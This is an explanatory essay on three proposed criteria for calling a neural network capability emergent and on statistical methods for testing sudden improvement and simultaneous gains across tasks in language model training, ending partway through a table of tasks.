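# Three criteria for calling a capability of a neural network emergent, and how to test them

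## Where the three criteria come from and what they say

In machine learning, emergence is the appearance of a capability in a neural network once the network is large enough or has trained for long enough. A capability is something a model can do, such as adding three-digit numbers, and researchers infer it from the model's performance on tasks that require it. They borrowed the word "emergence" from physics and biology, and now use it for several different things. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) proposes calling a capability emergent only if performance on a task that requires it improves suddenly, performance on several tasks improves at the same time, and at that point the model acquires a general structure that accounts for the gains. This narrower use comes from the study of phase transitions, such as the freezing of a liquid.

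### Terms from machine learning

These models are mostly transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each token that might come next. Its attention heads determine which earlier tokens it draws information from. Its parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers, store what it has learned.

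Training changes the parameters in small steps to lower the training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text. The usual loss for a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 if p is 1 and about 0.69 if p is 0.5.

Researchers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and test them to see what the model could do at each point. A training run also has a seed, which fixes its random starting point, so comparing runs that differ only in their seed shows how much of a result is due to chance. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* studies checkpoints from Pythia, a family of open language models with ten seeds at several model sizes.

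The scaling axis is the quantity that researchers increase while they measure performance. It can be the amount of training data (or the number of training steps), the number of parameters, or compute (the total number of arithmetic operations in training).

### The 2022 definition and the confusion after it

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) is the starting point for much of the later argument. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such an ability by extending the performance curve of the smaller models. When performance is plotted against scale, the curve stays near random guessing for a long stretch and then rises well above it. For example, on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models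 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, and the score then jumped at 13 billion parameters. For Google's LaMDA models, the jump came at 68 billion. The threshold is therefore not a fixed property of the ability, and Wei and colleagues noted that better training data might lower it.

The definition is looser than the curves that illustrate it. It compares small models with large ones but sets no condition on the sizes in between, so an ability that appeared gradually over a thousandfold increase in size would also qualify.

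Wei and colleagues also noted that a test that gives credit only for an exactly correct answer can hide steady progress. When they measured the loss on six of their tasks, it was already improving in small models whose scores were still near random. They thought scoring was at best a partial explanation for the jumps, since jumps also appeared on many multiple-choice and other classification tasks. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the jumps come from the choice of metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their argument as being that all-or-nothing scores jump at some scale while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

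Other researchers accepted that the jumps were real but disagreed about their cause. Some pointed to tasks that combine several skills, where performance stays low until the model has learned the last one. Others pointed to components inside the network that are of little use until they start to work together. Lubana and colleagues took this range of explanations as a sign that one label had come to cover several mechanisms. They also claimed that nobody had defined the concept before, which is too strong, because Wei and colleagues defined it in one sentence in 2022. A fairer complaint would be that this definition describes a pattern in test scores and does not specify what, if anything, has changed in the model.

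### Phases and order parameters

Wei and colleagues already used the term "phase transition", but for any dramatic change in behaviour that could not have been foreseen from smaller systems. Physicists use the term more precisely. They vary one quantity, the control variable, such as temperature, and observe how a system's properties change. A phase is a range of the control variable in which the properties change smoothly, and a phase transition is the change from one phase to another at a particular value of that variable. To study a transition, physicists look for an order parameter, a number that measures how far the organisation characteristic of the new phase has formed.

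Lubana and colleagues illustrate this with a collection of particles that cools from a gas to a liquid and then to a crystal. Two order parameters are enough to tell the phases apart. Density, the number of particles per unit of volume, goes up when the gas condenses. It does not identify the crystal, because a liquid is dense too. For that they use bond orientation:

Ψ₆ = (1/N) Σ exp(6iθ)

Here N is the number of neighbours of a particle, and θ is the angle of the line from the particle to each neighbour. The formula multiplies each angle by six, treats the result as the direction of an arrow of length 1, and averages the arrows. In a hexagonal crystal the six neighbours sit 60 degrees apart. Six times 60 degrees is a full turn, so all the arrows point the same way and their average has length 1. In a liquid the angles are irregular, and over many particles the arrows largely cancel.

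If 0 stands for low and 1 for high, the pair (density, bond orientation) is (0, 0) for the gas, (1, 0) for the liquid and (1, 1) for the crystal. The paper describes a neural network in the same notation. An untrained network is at (0, 0). It moves to (1, 0) when it learns one capability and to (1, 1) when it learns another.

The wording of the criteria depends on the difference between two kinds of transition. In a discontinuous, or first-order, transition, the order parameter jumps. At the boiling point, for example, liquid water is more than a thousand times as dense as steam, and no density in between is stable. In a continuous transition, the order parameter grows from zero without a jump. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) gives the example of a magnet with no external field. Its magnetisation is zero above a critical temperature and rises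 continuously from zero as the magnet cools below it.

In many continuous transitions, the order parameter m is 0 until the control variable x reaches a critical value c. Just beyond c, m is close to a(x − c)^β, where a is a positive constant and β is greater than 0 and at most 1. (For a magnet, x has to increase as the temperature falls.) The curve is unbroken but has a kink at c. If β is 1, the slope changes abruptly from 0 to a. If β is one half, the curve leaves the axis vertically, which an observer with only a few measurements could easily mistake for a jump.

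Kadanoff explains that, strictly speaking, phase transitions happen only in infinitely large systems. In a finite magnet, the magnetisation changes steeply but smoothly, and the change is steeper when there are more particles. A neural network is finite and is trained in separate steps, so "discontinuous" can only describe its learning curve approximately.

The other warning is that a jump need not mean a new kind of organisation. *Emergence*, a review by the physicist McKenzie (2025), illustrates this with the same liquid and gas. The density jumps at the boiling point, but a suitable path of temperatures and pressures turns the liquid into a gas with no jump. McKenzie therefore considers the difference between them one of degree. The review also lists systems, including glasses, that acquire new properties through a smooth crossover. If this is right, the jump in density is a poor model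 for emergence, because only the bond orientation in the cooling example marks the formation of a new order. This is also a good reason not to define emergence by a jump alone.

### The criteria

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, call a capability C emergent along a scaling axis if all of the following hold:

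1. The sudden-improvement criterion: "discontinuous improvement occurs in the performance of a task where C is required".
2. The simultaneous-gains criterion: "multiple tasks simultaneously show discontinuous performance improvement".
3. The structure criterion: the model "learns regularities underlying the data generating process", and the discontinuous progress in learning C "directly correlates with the learning of said regularities".

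The sudden-improvement criterion keeps what most people already meant by "emergent" and tightens the 2022 definition by excluding abilities that appear gradually. On its own, it would still include a jump caused by the scoring rule or by a trick that works on only one benchmark.

The simultaneous-gains criterion makes it unlikely that a narrow trick explains the gains. If scores on several different tasks rise at the same point, the model has probably just learned something the tasks have in common. This inference is not certain, because tasks can also share a scoring rule or an answer format. The definition also doesn't specify how many tasks are enough or whether all of them must require C.

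To meet the structure criterion, a researcher must name the common element. One example is in-context learning, a language model's ability to use earlier text in its input, such as a few worked examples, to predict what comes next. The regularity in the data is that earlier text helps determine the next token, and a model that has learned this improves on many tasks together. Syntax is a broader example. A model that has learned the rules of sentence formation should do better on any task whose answer must be a coherent sentence.

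### What emerges, on the authors' view

The structure criterion also changes what the word "emergent" applies to. For Lubana and colleagues, "what is emergent is the learning of a regularity", which an observer sees as a change in capabilities. Their definition is headed "emergence of a capability", but the capability is roughly like rigidity in a freezing liquid, a noticeable effect of the particles becoming ordered.

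The authors therefore want researchers to go beyond benchmark scores and find the equivalent of an order parameter, an evaluation that measures whether the model has learned one particular regularity that many tasks depend on. In their experiments with an artificial language, one such measure is whether the model's sentences are grammatical. They suggest looking at the tasks that improved together, guessing what those tasks share, and building a test for it. The test could then indicate when a separate training run will show the same jump in performance.

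The definition of "regularity" is deliberately informal. Its main property is that tasks become easier for a model that has learned it. This is broad enough to cover both attention to context and the whole of grammar, but it risks circularity. Almost any set of tasks shares some feature, and a researcher who looks for one after the scores have jumped will usually find it. The main protection against this is a separate test for the proposed regularity, which is much more effective if the researcher specifies it in advance.

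The authors present the criteria as one definition of emergence, not the only correct one. Lubana and colleagues (2024) mention another use of the term that they do not try to capture, in which a capability is emergent because it arose without explicit supervision. Physicists have not agreed on a definition either. McKenzie defines an emergent property as one that the whole system has and its parts lack, and says that discontinuity often accompanies emergence but may be neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The three criteria are best read as a proposal about which cases should be called emergent.

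### Two published wordings

The definition exists in two versions, and a capability can meet one but not the other. The September 2024 preprint uses "nonlinear" wherever the ICLR paper uses "discontinuous". The preprint's structure criterion is also longer. It requires that the model go through "a structural change that is instrumental" to learning C, and that the learning of that structure correlate with the nonlinear progress in C.

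Changing "nonlinear" to "discontinuous" makes the test stricter, because every curve with a jump is nonlinear but most nonlinear curves have no jump. Suppose that accuracy after n training examples is 1 − 1/√n. It rises smoothly from 90% after 100 examples to 99% after 10,000. This curve passes under a literal reading of the 2024 wording, as does nearly every other learning curve. Whether a curve is straight also depends on the plot, since growth in proportion to the logarithm of n is a straight line on a logarithmic axis and a bent one on an ordinary axis.

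The 2025 wording, read just as literally, excludes too much. A continuous transition has a kink and no jump, so it would fail, although physicists count it as a phase transition. This is a problem for the paper, which explains one of the capabilities in its experiments by percolation, the joining of small clusters into one large cluster as links accumulate, and describes that transition as continuous. The criterion needs to cover a rise, or a change of slope, that is sharp compared with the curve on either side of it. The word "sudden", used in the informal summary in both versions, is closer to that.

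The 2025 text weakens the structure criterion. The 2024 text sets two conditions, a causal role for the structure and a correlation in time, and the 2025 text keeps only the correlation. For example, engineers might change a training setting halfway through a run, and the model's scores for grammar and arithmetic might both jump at that step. Under the 2025 wording, the matching times would count in favour of emergence, even though grammar may have contributed nothing to the arithmetic. Under the 2024 wording, a researcher would also have to show that the model needed the grammar to learn the arithmetic, for example by preventing it from learning grammar and checking whether it still learns arithmetic.

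Lubana and colleagues do not seem to have given up the causal claim. The abstract of their 2025 paper still describes learning regularities as a cause of sudden growth in performance, and an appendix still contains the word "instrumental". Causation is now part of their explanation of emergence rather than part of the test for it.

The revision also moved the structure from the model to the data. The 2024 examples of a structure included particular attention heads, which are internal components of the model. The corresponding 2025 example is the learning of context-sensitivity, which is a pattern in the text. A researcher can check for that learning from the model's outputs alone, whereas checking a claim about attention heads requires examining the model's internals.

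## Testing for sudden improvement

A researcher can check the sudden-improvement criterion from a model's outputs alone. The researcher must decide, in order, which scaling axis to use, where along it to measure, how to score the answers, how many seeds to run, and how to tell a curve with a break from a smooth one. A poor choice at any stage can make steady improvement look sudden or hide a real jump.

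### The scaling axis and the checkpoints

A curve over training steps follows one model as it learns, while each point on a curve over model size comes from a separate training run. Researchers often use the same seed at every size to make the runs comparable, but Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, point out that the starting parameters it produces at one size have no meaningful relation to those at another. Chance therefore affects every point on a curve over model size. With training steps, a thousand late steps may not be equivalent to a thousand early ones if engineers change the size of the parameter updates or repeat the data. Lubana and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the update size constant and generating new sentences for every step, so that the number of steps is proportional to the amount of data.

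The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely we can measure the sharpness of a jump. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated when jumps occurred during the training of the Pythia models. The developers of Pythia saved a copy of each model at step 0, at every power of 2 up to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. A gap of 1,000 steps is 1% of the training so far at step 100,000, but half of it at step 2,000. If a score is low at one checkpoint and high 1,000 steps later, the rise may have taken one step or all 1,000. Baherwani and colleagues used the midpoint of the gap as their estimate.

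To find the gap, they used binary search, which halves the range of candidates each time and needs about eight evaluations instead of the 154 in a full sweep. This can efficiently date a jump but doesn't show that one occurred, because the search finds the point where a model first gets the answer right whether it improved suddenly or gradually. Testing the sudden-improvement criterion requires the whole curve.

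If a score jumps between checkpoints at steps 4,000 and 5,000, a researcher can restart the run from step 4,000 and save a checkpoint every ten steps to see whether the rise was sudden. If the rise spreads over 900 steps, it was gradual. Sparse measurements can also hide a real jump, because a sudden rise between two distant points on a climbing curve looks like part of a steady climb. Filling in the gaps between model sizes is expensive, because each new point requires training another model.

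The choice of axis matters as much as the spacing, because a logarithmic axis can make steady improvement look sudden. Researchers usually plot scale on such an axis, where equal distances represent multiplication by equal factors. If a model's accuracy grows in proportion to the number of training steps and reaches 100% at step 100,000, it is 0.1% at step 100, 1% at step 1,000 and 10% at step 10,000. On a logarithmic axis, the curve stays near zero for most of its length and then rises 90 points in the last tenfold increase in steps, even though accuracy grew by the same amount at every step.

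Early in training, a logarithmic axis has the opposite effect and makes sudden changes look gradual. A score that leaps between steps 10 and 100 appears to climb gently, even though the leap takes up less than 0.1% of a run of 143,000 steps. Stretching the axis can flatten a steep slope but not a true discontinuity, so plotting the same scores on both linear and logarithmic axes is an easy first check.

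### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, backed their claim that the metric creates the jumps with a simple calculation. It starts from the loss per token, which tends to fall smoothly as models grow. For illustration they let it follow a power law in the number of parameters N, with c greater than 0 and α less than 0:

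loss = (N/c)^α

Since the loss is −ln p, the probability p of the correct token is exp(−(N/c)^α), which climbs smoothly towards 1. Now let the answer be L tokens long and give credit only if every token is right, a rule called exact match. If the errors are independent of each other, then

exact-match accuracy ≈ p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Per-token accuracy | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match accuracy |
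|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

When a model's per-token accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.8, it makes three fewer errors per answer, down from five, and gains 11 points of exact match. Going from 0.8 to 0.95 removes only one and a half more errors but adds 49 points. Near 0.5, one extra percentage point of per-token accuracy adds about 0.02 points of exact match, and near 0.95 it adds about 6. The formula is continuous, but its long flat start and steep finish look like a jump when plotted on a logarithmic axis with a handful of model sizes.

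Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent. If a model tends to get answers entirely right or entirely wrong, its exact-match accuracy is higher than p^L, and at the extreme it equals p. The scoring rule then bends the curve less than the table suggests.

Multiple-choice grading can also make a gradual improvement look sudden. It gives full credit if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise. On a question with two options, a model goes from no credit to full credit when its probability for the correct option rises from 0.49 to 0.51. The Brier score, which here is the squared gap between 1 and that probability, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

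Small test sets make the flat part of the curve look flatter. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% scores zero on a test of 100 items with probability 0.999^100, or about 90%. The probability is still 37% with 1,000 items, and falls to 5% with about 3,000. The model in the top row of the table gets half its tokens right but has an exact-match accuracy of 0.1%, so on a typical test it would look unable to do the task at all.

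### The evidence for a mirage, and its limits

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, performance on the longer answers jumped. The curve became smooth when they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance (the number of tokens one must substitute, add or delete to get the correct answer). They also generated more test problems and found that every model beat chance even under exact match. The extra problems matter because they removed the flat stretch at zero accuracy without changing the metric.

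"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" surveyed BIG-Bench, a benchmark with more than 200 tasks. It found that two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for over 92% of the abilities that an earlier hand-made list had marked as emergent. This figure would be more informative if compared with the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two metrics. A more direct test used tasks on which the LaMDA models' scores had jumped under multiple-choice grading, and found that the jumps disappeared under the Brier score.

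Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced apparent jumps by changing the metric. Small image classifiers got steadily better at recognising single handwritten digits as they grew, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when the researchers gave credit only for getting a whole set of digits right. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) mentions a similar effect of the metric for networks that learn whether a set of bits contains an odd number of ones (parity).

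This is good evidence that a jump in exact match does not establish a sudden change in the model, but weaker evidence that no sudden change took place. The largest of the four GPT-3 models has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, and a line through four points will look smooth under many metrics even if ability changes suddenly between them. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that large language models may still have emergent abilities.

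Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* includes some replies. Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, has argued that for arithmetic only the right answer matters. That is a good reason for a user to care about exact match, but the criterion is meant to detect a change in what the model has learned, and a useful threshold can lie anywhere on a smooth curve. The computer scientist Tianshi Li objected that the 2023 paper doesn't explain which metrics will show a jump, or when, so the abilities remain unpredictable. For exact match, we can predict this with the formula p^L, provided that we can predict p.

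Alex Tamkin of Anthropic replied that some jumps remain under continuous metrics, and later work supports him. Researchers have reported that performance on several tasks rises suddenly at the same training loss, even under continuous metrics. Baherwani and colleagues found sharp rises in the probability that Pythia models assign to the correct token.

### When a continuous metric misses the task

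Lubana and colleagues raise a different objection, that a continuous metric can ignore the structure of the task. Their example is 10 + 11 = 21. The wrong answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, so each has a token edit distance of 1, yet 22 is off by 1 and 11 is off by 10. (The formula they print averages the differences between digits, which is a different metric from the one in the 2023 paper. It gives 0.5 for both answers, not the 1 they state. The tie remains either way.)

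The example shows that token edit distance poorly measures how close an answer is to the correct value. A smooth curve on this metric may therefore reflect progress at something other than addition, such as producing plausible digits. The example does not show that models learn addition suddenly. That would require scoring the same outputs by a metric that respects place value, such as absolute error, and finding a jump. Absolute error also gives partial credit, and it might fall just as smoothly.

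Closeness in value may not be the right thing to measure either. A model that adds column by column and makes one mistake in the tens has carried out as much of the procedure correctly as a model that makes one mistake in the units. The objection to edit distance also doesn't apply to the extra test problems or the Brier scores, which don't use it.

Zhao and colleagues deal with the problem better by taking the largest loss on any token in each answer, then averaging these losses over the answers. One wrong token is enough to fail exact match. This metric also depends on the worst token, but it is continuous. Averaging the loss over all the tokens of a long answer would hide the one that makes it wrong. For most tasks, it is sensible to report exact match together with a continuous metric that fits what a correct answer requires, and to choose both before looking at the curves.

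### How averages over seeds mislead

If ten training runs each jump from 0% to 100% at different times spread over training, their average rises in steps of ten points and looks gradual. Baherwani and colleagues compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and found that the ability to complete a repeated string appeared at a different point in each run. It appeared earlier on average in larger models, and never appeared in some of the smaller ones. Different items of the same task also jumped at different times within a run, so averaging over items makes improvement look gradual too. They therefore worked mainly with single prompts, although success on one prompt is weak evidence of a capability.

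Averaging runs can blur a jump but cannot create one, because an average is never steeper than the steepest curve in it. The sharp rises in Lubana and colleagues' curves, which are averages over three seeds, therefore do not come from the averaging. The simplest way to avoid blurring is to plot every run separately. Some researchers may prefer to shift the runs so that their jumps line up and then average them. However, if they line up noisy curves at their steepest points, the average will show a jump even if the curves contain only noise. They can avoid this by using half of the test items to find each run's steepest point and the other half to draw its curve.

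Random seeds cause a different problem when researchers vary model size. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They varied the number of layers and the number of attention heads per layer separately, and ran 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes, the scores formed a low group and a high group, with few runs in between. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score and the share of runs with accuracy above 20% rose more gradually. The two groups remained when the team scored runs by the loss on the weakest token instead of exact match, so the scoring rule alone had not produced them.

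Training only one model at each size can easily make such a gradual shift look like a jump. Suppose the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive sizes. A study that trains one model at each size then has a 57% chance of finding a threshold, with every smaller model failing and every larger one succeeding. The location of that threshold would vary from study to study. In a counting task with 250 seeds, Zhao and colleagues found one seed whose scores jumped suddenly as size increased and another whose scores rose almost in a straight line.

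The counting task also produced an average accuracy curve that no single model followed. As the networks got wider, average accuracy first fell and then rose, because the proportion of runs that succeeded did the same. Among the successful runs, accuracy rose throughout.

Training a large language model hundreds of times costs too much, so Zhao and colleagues took a shortcut with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values and trained it further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They did this 80 times for each mixture:

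- With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored close to 0%. Guessing would give 25%, but these models had not learned to answer in the required format.
- With 10%, the runs split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or above.
- With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored at about the guessing level or better.

The split at 10% was also visible in the loss. A dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the closest one with a single peak, gave p < 0.001. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B had no such failures at 10%, and all its runs scored around or above the guessing level. Because the models had already learned the exam once and were mostly relearning its format, the experiment provides little evidence about how they first acquire knowledge. It does show that whether a model of a fixed size fails or succeeds can depend on chance, even if the model is a pretrained language model.

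A third experiment shows why an average is not enough. The task was to turn statements into questions, and a model could learn either the correct grammatical rule or a simpler rule that fails on harder sentences. The three-layer models' scores clustered around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The two groups could have similar averages, even though the smaller models apply no rule consistently and the larger ones nearly always do.

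A capability can appear suddenly in every training run that acquires it, while the chance of acquiring it rises gradually with model size. It then meets the criterion over training but not over model size, so a claim of sudden improvement has to specify training or model size. The change with size can also be abrupt. In the addition task, no two-layer model succeeded reliably, but a group of high-scoring runs appeared at three layers, which Zhao and colleagues take to be the minimum depth for learning the task.

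### Breaks hidden in a smooth loss

A smooth loss curve can be as misleading as a jump, because it can hide sudden improvements. Total training loss averages over a vast number of tokens, and sudden improvements on different tokens at different times add up to a gentle slope. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to find these improvements without deciding in advance which skill to look for. They split the loss by example and by direction. A direction is a fixed combination of changes to the model's parameters, and every training step moves the model some distance along each of many directions.

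Their method, POLCA, begins by selecting directions. At intervals during training, it finds those along which the slope of the loss changes fastest, and it discards any that bring no overall improvement. For each example and each direction, it then estimates how much the model's movement changed the loss:

change in loss ≈ (slope of the loss along the direction) × (distance moved) + a correction for curvature

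Adding up these changes over training gives one curve for each combination of example and direction. Finally, an algorithm groups curves of similar shape, and the researchers look at what the examples in each group have in common.

They first tried this on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. They measured it every 20 steps on 5,000 output digits. Grouping the digits by their ordinary loss curves mostly sorted them by position in the answer and did not isolate carrying, the skill of taking a 1 over from the previous column. In the group with the largest proportion of carries, only 51% of the digits involved one, compared with 97% with POLCA. None of the groups based on ordinary loss curves had a break after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off, but 36% of the POLCA groups did.

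A second model, with 40 million parameters, was trained on Wikipedia. For 22 of the 26 directions that remained after filtering, at least one group had a simple grammatical description. One such group consisted of places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some of these groups improved suddenly along their direction while their ordinary loss fell smoothly.

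The comparison on carrying somewhat overstates POLCA's advantage, because the percentages are for the best group. POLCA forms a new set of groups for each direction, so it has many more chances to find a good one. An older method that splits the loss by individual parameters reached 79%, so part of the gain comes simply from splitting the loss.

A break along one direction also does not meet the sudden-improvement criterion by itself, because it is only one component of the change in performance. The ordinary loss on the carrying examples was smoother than that component. A hidden break is therefore best treated as a reason to test further. In this case, a researcher could build a test of only sums with carries and check whether the score rises suddenly. The method also needs frequent checkpoints, which Kangaslahti and colleagues say may be too costly for large models.

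### Comparing a break with a smooth alternative

Judging a curve by eye is unreliable, and the common numerical substitute is not much better. Zhao and colleagues call it "breakthroughness", and Schaeffer and colleagues use the same quantity as an emergence score. Both took it from the BIG-Bench project. For scores y₁, y₂ and so on, in order of scale, it is

B = (highest score − lowest score) / √median((yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

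with a minus sign if the lowest score comes after the highest. The scores 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.82 and 0.83 give B = 83. An even climb from 0 to 0.83 in four steps gives B = 4. So far the measure works. But six scores of 0 followed by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 make the median zero and B infinite, although the rise is perfectly steady once it starts. A small test set, which turns low scores into zeros, inflates B in the same way. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves regard a high value as only suggestive.

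Kangaslahti and colleagues date a break by comparing the change just after each step t with the change just before it. For a score f and a window Δ, the break is at the t that gives the largest value of

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Because a loss falls, the sign has to be reversed, or the formula will find the end of the drop instead of its start. Like binary search, the formula returns a date for every curve, including a smooth one.

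A stricter test fits the data twice, once with a smooth curve and once with the same curve plus a jump or a kink at whichever point fits best. The second fit will always be at least as good, because it has more free parameters. To check whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce, the researcher simulates many sets of scores from the smooth curve, with the same checkpoints and the same number of test items, and finds the best break in each set. The break in the real data counts only if it improves the fit more than nearly all the simulated breaks do.

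The result depends heavily on which smooth curve the data are tested against. A steep enough S-shaped curve can imitate any jump, so the researcher has to limit its steepness beforehand. For exact match, the argument of Schaeffer and colleagues supplies a natural smooth curve, which is the per-token accuracy measured at each checkpoint, raised to the power L, the number of tokens in the answer. If this curve reproduces the rise, the scoring rule may be the whole explanation, and the remaining step is to run the same test on per-token accuracy.

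### What a convincing pass looks like

Suppose ten training runs of one model differ only in their random seeds, and each is tested on the same 3,000 items. In nine runs, the loss on the weakest token of each answer falls slowly for tens of thousands of steps, then falls more in 200 steps than in the previous 20,000, then returns to its slow decline. Exact match rises over the same 200 steps. The rise takes just as long when measured at checkpoints every ten steps, it is sharp on both linear and logarithmic axes, and simulated smooth curves almost never produce one as sharp. This supports a claim of sudden improvement even if the nine runs jump thousands of steps apart, because the claim is about what happens within a run. The published figure should also include the tenth run, which did not show this pattern.

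Showing that a capability improves suddenly with model size would take dozens of training runs at each of several closely spaced sizes, and the share of successful runs would have to rise sharply from one size to the next. The addition models of Zhao and colleagues come close to meeting this test between two and three layers, but with more layers their success rate rises too gradually.

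## Testing for simultaneous gains across tasks

Under the simultaneous-gains criterion, jumps in performance at the same point on several tasks are a sign of a shared cause. This works only if performance on unrelated tasks rarely jumps at the same point. Such coincidences are common in language model training, so a researcher has to design the test to exclude them.

### Choosing the tasks and dating the jumps

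The researcher starts with a guess about the structure, such as English grammar, and lists the test tasks and controls before looking at any curves. The test tasks should need grammar, as turning statements into questions and correcting verb endings do. The controls should not need grammar but should resemble the test tasks in difficulty and scoring; two-digit addition is one candidate. If the grammar tasks improve sharply at the same time and the controls do so at other times, a shared cause is plausible. If all the tasks improve sharply at the same time, the cause probably affects the whole model.

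The lists have to come first because a search for tasks that jump together will nearly always find some. Suppose that 20 unrelated tasks each jump at a random point in a training run, and that three jumps count as simultaneous if they fall within 5% of the run's length. Any given three tasks have only a 0.7% chance of meeting this standard, but 20 tasks contain 1,140 groups of three, so the researcher can expect about eight groups to meet it by chance.

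Each task then needs an acquisition date. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) counts a task as acquired when accuracy is at least 50% at three checkpoints in a row, so that one lucky score cannot set the date. But a fixed accuracy threshold can give quite different dates to two tasks whose per-token accuracy rises together. Under exact-match scoring, a model reaches 50% on two-token answers when its per-token accuracy is 71%, but on 20-token answers it needs 97%. It is safer to date the start of each rise on a continuous metric.

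### How close counts as simultaneous

The definition does not say how close together the gains on different tasks must start. It can hardly require the same training step, because Lubana and colleagues describe narrower tasks as starting to improve once the model has learned the grammar of their artificial language. A model may need some further training before it can use what it has learned, so a slight delay fits their account. But if any delay is acceptable, every later improvement can be attributed to the same structure, so the researcher has to set a limit beforehand.

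One way to choose the tolerance for calling gains simultaneous is to split the items of a single task into random halves and find when each half's score jumps. The halves will differ a little because items of the same task can jump at different times. That difference is the smallest sensible tolerance, since two different tasks can't be expected to agree more closely than two halves of the same task. The tolerance should also be narrow enough that the control tasks' gains don't count as simultaneous, or the test can't distinguish the controls from the tasks being tested. It should be a proportion of the training so far, not a fixed number of steps.

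### Matches without a shared structure

Many benchmarks share an answer format, so their scores could jump together when a model learns that format, even if its knowledge of each subject grows slowly. Zhao and colleagues, citing earlier work, attribute the jump in MMLU scores to models learning the multiple-choice format. Read literally, the criteria might accept this case, because the format is a pattern that helps with many tasks. But the emergent capability would be answering multiple-choice questions, not understanding law or chemistry. Testing the same knowledge with open questions would show which of the two had improved.

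Engineers also change the training partway through a run, for example by adding more code to the data or altering the learning rate, which scales the size of each parameter update. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (*PolyPythias*, 2025) trained the extra seeds of the Pythia models and tracked how fast the models' internal representations of linguistic information changed. The rate of change roughly followed the learning-rate schedule and peaked around step 2,000, when the learning rate stopped rising. Most of their performance measures had begun to improve around step 1,000. Because the runs used a single schedule, they can't show how much of this shared timing it caused. Repeating a run with the change at a different step would show whether the jumps move with it. If they do, the new data or setting triggered them, but it may still have taught the model several unrelated things at once,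 and only the control tasks can help test for that.

Widely spaced checkpoints can make jumps that happened far apart look simultaneous. To save computing costs, van der Wal and colleagues ran their benchmarks at steps 1,000, 3,000 and 13,000 and then every 10,000 steps. With this spacing, jumps at steps 4,000 and 12,000 would both show up first at step 13,000, although the second took three times as much training. The full set of released checkpoints would separate them.

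The most stubborn problem is that better models are better at nearly everything. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, cites work by Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto in which a single component accounts for about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. (A component is a weighted combination of the scores, and the first is the one along which the models differ most.) Amin's own analysis of five benchmarks agrees. It uses the participation ratio, which is 1 if all the variation lies along one component and 5 if it is spread evenly over five:

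d = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along component i. For one group of 26 models, d was 1.38, so the largest component carried roughly 84% of the variation. For another group of 27 models, d was 1.22 and the largest component carried roughly 90%.

A strong common factor does not show that the tasks jump together. For example, if the five largest of eight differently sized models can do one task and the three largest can do another, the scores have a correlation of 0.6 even though the abilities appear at different sizes. The common factor is therefore a baseline. Gains on tasks that share a structure should coincide more closely than general improvement can explain.

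### A common threshold in training loss

The best-known report of shared timing in real language models comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They plotted performance against training loss instead of model size or compute. Their main experiment followed three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, through 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They tested each on twelve tasks of six kinds:

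| Kind of task | English | Chinese | Performance as the loss falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | TriviaQA | NLPCC-KBQA | Improves from the start |
| Choosing what happens next | HellaSwag | ClozeT | Improves from the start |
| Reading comprehension | RACE | C3 | Improves from the start |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | CLUEWSC | Improves from the start |
| Examinations | MMLU | C-Eval | At chance until the loss is about 2.2 |
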